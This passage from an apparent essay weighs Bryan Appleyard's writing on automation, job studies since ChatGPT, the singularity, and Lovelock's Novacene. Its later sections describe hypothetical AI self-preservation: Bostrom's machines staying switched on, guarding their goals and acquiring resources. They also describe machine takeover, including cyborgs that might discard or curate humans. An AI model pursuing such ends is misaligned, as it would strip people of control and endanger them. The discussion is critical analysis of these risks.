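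Some of this evidence is weak. Page was speaking casually, and predicting that governments will suspect people who stay offline does not mean wanting them to. Appleyard exaggerates when he says that Google had a global monopoly of online advertising, though American judges ruled in 2024 and 2025 that it had illegally monopolised internet search and parts of the advertising market. The companies also did not get the "absolute and unchallengeable access to information" that he says they wanted. Since 2018 European regulators have been able to fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for misusing personal data.

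Appleyard's general point is better than his examples. He suggests that futurologists try to make up for their inaccuracy by enforcing the future instead of just predicting it. He doubts that this can work, but a company that spends billions on building what it predicts is more likely to be right than an outsider. In the August essay he quotes a Forbes contributor, Mitch Free, who told displaced workers that "the market always wins, you cannot stop it". People who believe this will not try to stop it, so the prediction helps the companies whether or not it is true.

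### Will there be new jobs?

Defenders of automation say that machines have always created new and better jobs, and will again. Appleyard replies that people no longer believe this, and that any new jobs will probably go to "serf-like attenders to the needs of the machine". He offers little evidence beyond public disbelief, which is a poor guide to future employment.

The American novelist Jane Haddam attacked the essay within days in *Symphony for Mr. Ludd*. She calls it a "monumental" failure of imagination, because nobody can picture the next kind of work before it exists. She adds that technology companies need customers, so it is not in their interest to leave everyone destitute. She also objects to Appleyard's remark that Silicon Valley consists of "very strange people", which she takes to mean weirdos.

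She is right about the weirdos, since strange people can build useful machines. Her point about customers is less convincing. Each company saves money by cutting its own wage bill, even if all of them suffer when nobody can afford their products. Haddam also allows that the middle class who buy the products may be in India and China, which would do little to help a cashier in Leeds. And although people failed to imagine the jobs that appeared in the past, that does not guarantee there will be enough jobs in the future.

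A better argument, from economists, is that automation can either raise or lower employment in the same job, depending on how much more people buy when the price falls. Suppose that AI lets one lawyer do the work of two, and the price of legal work falls by half. If clients then buy three times as much, firms need 50 per cent more lawyers. If they buy only one and a half times as much, firms need 25 per cent fewer. Automation can also create new tasks. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, treats the net effect as still uncertain.

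### What has happened since ChatGPT

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest of the recent American studies, uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks language models could help with, and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth it rose by 4 per cent.

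Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. The losses were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or grew where they use it to assist with their work.

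Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. Part of the gap may reflect a worse market for all graduates. In one comparison, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth fell from about 18 percentage points to 9 once they allowed for how many workers in each occupation had been to college. Part of the gap also opened before ChatGPT. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against higher rates, one of the main rival explanations.

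A Danish study gives more reason for doubt. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism, and their answers were linked to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2 per cent. Early-career jobs had declined in several of these occupations, as in America, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. However, the records end in December 2024, when the tools were much weaker, and the comparison could miss employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

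They also found some of the new work that Appleyard doubted. About 17 per cent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output or writing policies for its use. Checking AI output is a way of attending to a machine, but these workers were not paid any less. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports an American survey of 1,250 workers in which about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI.

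In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in an occupation less exposed to AI and count as employed, whether or not it is the better job that optimists promised.

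Freelance writing comes closest to Appleyard's robot that does the work a little worse and a little cheaper. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that writers' monthly earnings on an online platform had fallen by 5.2 per cent four months after ChatGPT's release. Another found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent. A client can replace a freelancer without dismissing anyone, by not placing the next order. Young people whom firms never hire are in a similar position. It is hard for them to protest because they have no employer to put pressure on, whereas the Luddites could break frames and the Underground's ticket staff could strike.

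## What Appleyard says about superintelligence itself

Appleyard has written far more about the people who expect a superintelligence than about what one would be like. His main statement on superintelligence itself is his preface to Awret's *The Singularity* (2016), a collection of replies to a 2010 paper by David Chalmers. Most of the replies first appeared in the Journal of Consciousness Studies, and the contributors include Kurzweil, Dennett and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

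The paper is about the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2017) quotes Good's conclusion that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity would be "the last invention that man need ever make", a phrase Appleyard repeated almost word for word in 2014. People who quote Good's sentence often leave out its ending, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

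Chalmers turned the idea into a step-by-step argument. He uses "AI" for a machine as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. People will build AI within centuries, unless something prevents them.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, unless something prevents it.
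3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, unless something prevents it.

He supports the first step by pointing to several independent routes, only one of which has to work. Engineers might copy the brain's structure in software, simulate evolution, or train learning programs on more data. The second step requires a method that people can keep improving. Having children, for example, produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the process to get something much cleverer. Software engineers, by contrast, can usually improve on their last program.

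The third step is the least certain. It requires that a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. After 25 such improvements the machine would be about eleven times as intelligent as the original, if anyone could measure intelligence on such a scale. But if each gain were half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent, and there would be no explosion. Chalmers thinks the gains are more likely to grow than to shrink. He points out that Alan Turing's brain was not very different from that of an average person, who invents nothing of importance, but Turing helped to invent the computer.

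Some contributors reject the argument. According to Cave, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield doubts that computation can ever lead to understanding, and Fourmilab mentions another who objects that computing power is not the ability to design. Appleyard instead writes in his preface that if a singularity did occur, "there is nothing merely human that is worth saying" about it. Cave groups him with Murray Shanahan, a roboticist who suspects that people lack the concepts to understand such an alien being, much as an earthworm cannot understand the person who steps on it. Appleyard still wants people to discuss the singularity, because it has a hold on the modern imagination and because he thinks people are already letting their machines overtake them.

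### What people could know in advance

The word "singularity" may have encouraged Appleyard's view. In his 2014 Spectator essay, he explains that it comes from physics, where it means the point at the centre of a black hole where the known laws break down. Technologists borrowed it for the moment when the rules that have ordered human life end. But physicists know a good deal about black holes without seeing inside one. They can work out a black hole's mass from the stars that orbit it and calculate how close a spacecraft could go and still escape.

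In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tries to work out the equivalent for machines. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so we shouldn't assume that a very clever machine will be kind. He also argues that most final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Whether a machine's goal is to prove theorems or make paperclips, it would do better if it stayed switched on, kept its goal unchanged, improved its abilities and acquired more energy and computers. People could therefore expect a conflict over resources without knowing the machine's final goal, just as an amateur can expect to lose to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves.

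Other contributors to Awret's book give reasons to doubt this. The cosmologist Frank Tipler follows Immanuel Kant in linking intelligence to moral goodness, and argues that the singularity will inevitably be good. But many brilliant people have been cruel, which counts against his argument. Shanahan speculates that a superintelligence might reach a kind of enlightenment and lose interest in creating and destroying things. This is harder to rule out, and Bostrom claims only that his pattern holds for a wide range of goals. But companies build machines to do things and would probably treat one that had no goals as a failed product and try again.

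Appleyard does not seem to have published a signed reply to Bostrom. He comes closest to discussing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, in the Spectator essay, which appeared in the same week as Bostrom's book. He writes there that the machine might save people or kill them, that its mood is as unpredictable as Prince Philip's, and that it may turn out to be "an Old rather than a New Testament god".

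This is a joke, but it includes a worthwhile point that a mere human can make. If a machine might kill everyone and nobody could tell beforehand, people have an excellent reason not to build it. Appleyard's claim that a superintelligence is beyond human judgement therefore supports Bostrom's caution, though it would also mean that people had no way to make the machine safer. Appleyard does not draw this conclusion, perhaps because in 2014 he thought the prospect absurd.

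Appleyard could have found a more thorough critic of Bostrom in Neil Lawrence, now professor of machine learning at Cambridge, whose later book Appleyard admired. In *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), Lawrence complains that people quote Bostrom "as gospel" on machine learning although he is a philosopher. Lawrence then wrote a longer set of counter-arguments in *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016). His complaint about Bostrom's training is a fair warning to Bostrom's readers, but it does not show where Bostrom's reasoning fails, and it would apply to Appleyard too.

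### The making of Novacene

Appleyard is credited on a 2019 book that discusses superintelligence at length. Its main author, James Lovelock, was an independent scientist who invented a detector sensitive enough to find traces of industrial chemicals all over the world. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life.

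Appleyard describes working with Lovelock in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, a profile for Noema magazine. When he first visited Lovelock in 1988, he saw a radioactivity warning on the gate and wondered whether his host was deranged. He wondered again three decades later, when Lovelock wrote a 55,000-word text so odd that it baffled his publisher, and the text came to Appleyard. His doubts soon gave way to "Ah, I see!" Over three months he shortened, clarified and organised the text and added some poetry. The book was published as *Novacene*, by James Lovelock "with Bryan Appleyard", around Lovelock's hundredth birthday.

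Lovelock's argument begins with the sun, which grows hotter as it ages. He estimates that its output has risen by 20 per cent over the past 3.5 billion years. That should have heated the Earth's surface to 50°C and set off a runaway greenhouse effect that would have sterilised the planet. He thinks life prevented this. To show how, he and Andrew Watson wrote a computer simulation in 1983 of a planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies warm the planet by absorbing sunlight, and white ones cool it by reflecting sunlight. White daisies spread when the planet gets too hot and black ones spread when it gets too cold, so the temperature stays steady without any deliberate control.

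Lovelock believed that human beings became powerful enough to change the planet in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that pumped water out of coal mines. The Novacene is his name for the next age, in which electronic beings take over. He called them cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh. He saw an early sign of them in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi to a superhuman standard within 24 hours. *James Lovelock at 100* reprints his comparison of AlphaZero with Stockfish, then the best conventional chess program. Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so Lovelock concluded that AlphaZero relied on a form of intuition instead of brute force.

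In *Novacene*, Lovelock expects AI systems to design and build their own successors, which will then evolve by natural selection. He expects these successors, which he calls cyborgs, to think 10,000 times as fast as humans and to see people much as people see plants. But he argues that they would protect living things, including people, because living things keep the Earth cool and heat would endanger cyborgs too.

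Appleyard writes in the profile that the cyborgs could digest all human thought since the first settlements, 12,000 years ago, "in minutes". But at 10,000 times human speed, a cyborg would need 1.2 years to get through 12,000 years of just one person's thinking. To do it in ten minutes, it would have to think about 630 million times as fast as a person. Roughly 100 billion people have lived in that time. If they lived for 30 years on average, one cyborg thinking at 10,000 times human speed would need about 300 million years to think everything they thought, though many cyborgs could share the work. Reading only what people wrote down would be much quicker. None of this weakens Lovelock's argument, since a being that does a year's thinking in under an hour would be formidable enough.

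### Why would the cyborgs keep people?

The argument goes wrong at the end. Forests and marine algae help to cool the Earth by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, whereas people mostly add it. Meehan Crist, in *Our Cyborg Progeny* in the London Review of Books, writes that it is "not at all clear" that humans are needed to control the climate, and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep them out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. Lovelock expects the Novacene to last only about a century, and by his own figures the sun will brighten by about six parts in a billion in that time. Almost all the warming that cyborgs would have to deal with would therefore come from greenhouse gases, and getting rid of people would be one way to stop the emissions.

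Lovelock himself was inconsistent about this. In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, he said that the new beings "will need us to regulate the climate". But in a passage of the book that appears in Mind Matters' *Pioneer Environmentalist* (2022), he says they will need people and other organic life "initially at least". He also expected the cyborgs to cool the planet by other kinds of geoengineering, according to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*. If those methods worked well enough, the cyborgs could eventually do without forests and algae as well.

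Cyborgs and people also need different climates. Manufacturers commonly rate industrial chips for temperatures from −40°C to 85°C. Lovelock can explain why cyborgs would not let the Earth reach 85°C, because a runaway greenhouse effect would begin long before that. But he gives them no comparable reason to avoid an average of −20°C, where computers would run well but farming would fail almost everywhere. Powell (2019), writing about the book for NBC News, adds that cyborgs would need neither oxygen nor water and might decide to remake the Earth's ecosystem.

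Even if the cyborgs did keep people, they might not keep many. Lovelock imagines them exhibiting live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. A collection of a few thousand would preserve the species without protecting the other eight billion people.

Lovelock reasons much as Bostrom does. He assumes the cyborgs will want to survive and works out what they would need, without claiming to know what they will ultimately want. Bostrom reaches a darker conclusion because he also considers what else machines could do with the land, energy and materials that people use. Lovelock would need to show that people are worth more to the cyborgs than those resources, and he doesn't. Appleyard had helped to produce a book full of the predictions that he had called worthless in his preface.

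### Lovelock's opinions and Appleyard's

Most reviewers enjoyed *Novacene* without quite believing it. In *When Computers Rule the World*, Gribbin disclosed that he was Lovelock's friend and biographer, and called the book as important as anything Lovelock had written. The Economist found it "mind-stretching". Resurgence's *The Next Evolutionary Step* called it "unapologetically loopy" but conceded that people could meet worse fates than the one Lovelock describes. Crist, who thought it "a bit nuts", complained that it has no citations and reads like a patchwork of conversations and rants, possibly because three months of editing had not removed every trace of the original manuscript.

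Appleyard is careful to attribute the predictions to Lovelock. He begins a newspaper article about the book by announcing that cyborgs will rule the world by the end of the century, but soon explains that these are Lovelock's latest thoughts. In the Noema profile he again attributes the forecast to Lovelock. He does admire Lovelock, calling his ideas crazy "in the best possible way" and saying that, like great art, they take people out of themselves. But people can admire an idea in this way without believing it, so the praise does not show that Appleyard had come to expect cyborgs.

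Appleyard judged Lovelock more gently than Kurzweil. In 2014 he mocked believers in the singularity for expecting progress to accelerate exponentially until "what once took thousands of years will happen in seconds". Lovelock expects much the same. In a sentence that Crist quotes, he says that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, will bring big steps "in a few years, then a few months and, finally, in a few seconds". Appleyard summarises this acceleration in the profile without objecting. He ends by warning that "over-earnest minds" may miss the depth of Lovelock's thought, and he never excused Kurzweil in this way.

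He also praises Gaia, in his own voice, for removing humanity "from the pedestal on which it had placed itself". Six years earlier, he had condemned the religion of the singularity because it did not exalt humanity. The two judgements can be reconciled. Kurzweil promises that people will escape ageing, death and their own bodies, whereas Appleyard takes Gaia to mean that they must accept their dependence on one planet they cannot leave. He seems to object less to humbling people than to promising them an escape. This would explain why he liked Lovelock's jokes about settling Mars, but not why he was so relaxed about machines that would keep people as houseplants.

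### Servants that might take over

The public record of Appleyard's views since ChatGPT appeared is thin. The main signed piece is *What will remain of us if the machines take over?*, his Engelsberg Ideas review of Lawrence's *The Atomic Human* (2024). The review does not mention chatbots. The book's title refers to whatever would be left of a person after machines had sliced away every ability they could copy. Lawrence thinks something would be left, and finds it in human limitations. Computers can pass all their information to one another almost instantly, but two people, even old friends, have to work out what the other is thinking from talk and observation, and never fully succeed. Appleyard calls this mystery "the story of our evolution and our lives".

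No advance in AI could refute this account of what makes people special, because it does not rest on anything that people do better. For the same reason, it will not stop machines from taking over, a danger that Appleyard recognizes. Lawrence warns of what he calls System Zero, computers that gather so much personal data that they can anticipate what people want and choose what they see. Such a system does not understand prejudice or social context, but Lawrence fears that machines could still come to dominate people's lives because they communicate without human limits. Appleyard had made a similar point in *The Brain Is Wider Than the Sky* about people simplifying themselves for machines. This is what he meant in his preface by people letting their machines overtake them, and it would be a danger even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

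Appleyard is less convincing on what machines can do. He says the computer on a desk is "no better than a screaming baby", and that computers work only because people keep them in special rooms and remove uncertainty from their surroundings. But power stations also need constant attention, and whole countries depend on them. A system that works only in controlled surroundings can still determine what a billion people read, and comparing it to a baby makes it harder to see why anyone should worry.

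Lawrence concludes that people must make sure machines remain their servants. Appleyard agrees: "of course we must, but will we?" This separates him from Lovelock, whose cyborgs would be "neither our servants nor our oppressors", as Resurgence puts it. Appleyard does not say what would keep machines as servants, whether laws, an off switch or a decision not to build some of them. His doubts are about human folly, and he finds little hope in the rapt faces of coders, gamers and Mark Zuckerberg. Bostrom worries that even sensible people who tried hard might fail, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals it could safely pursue.
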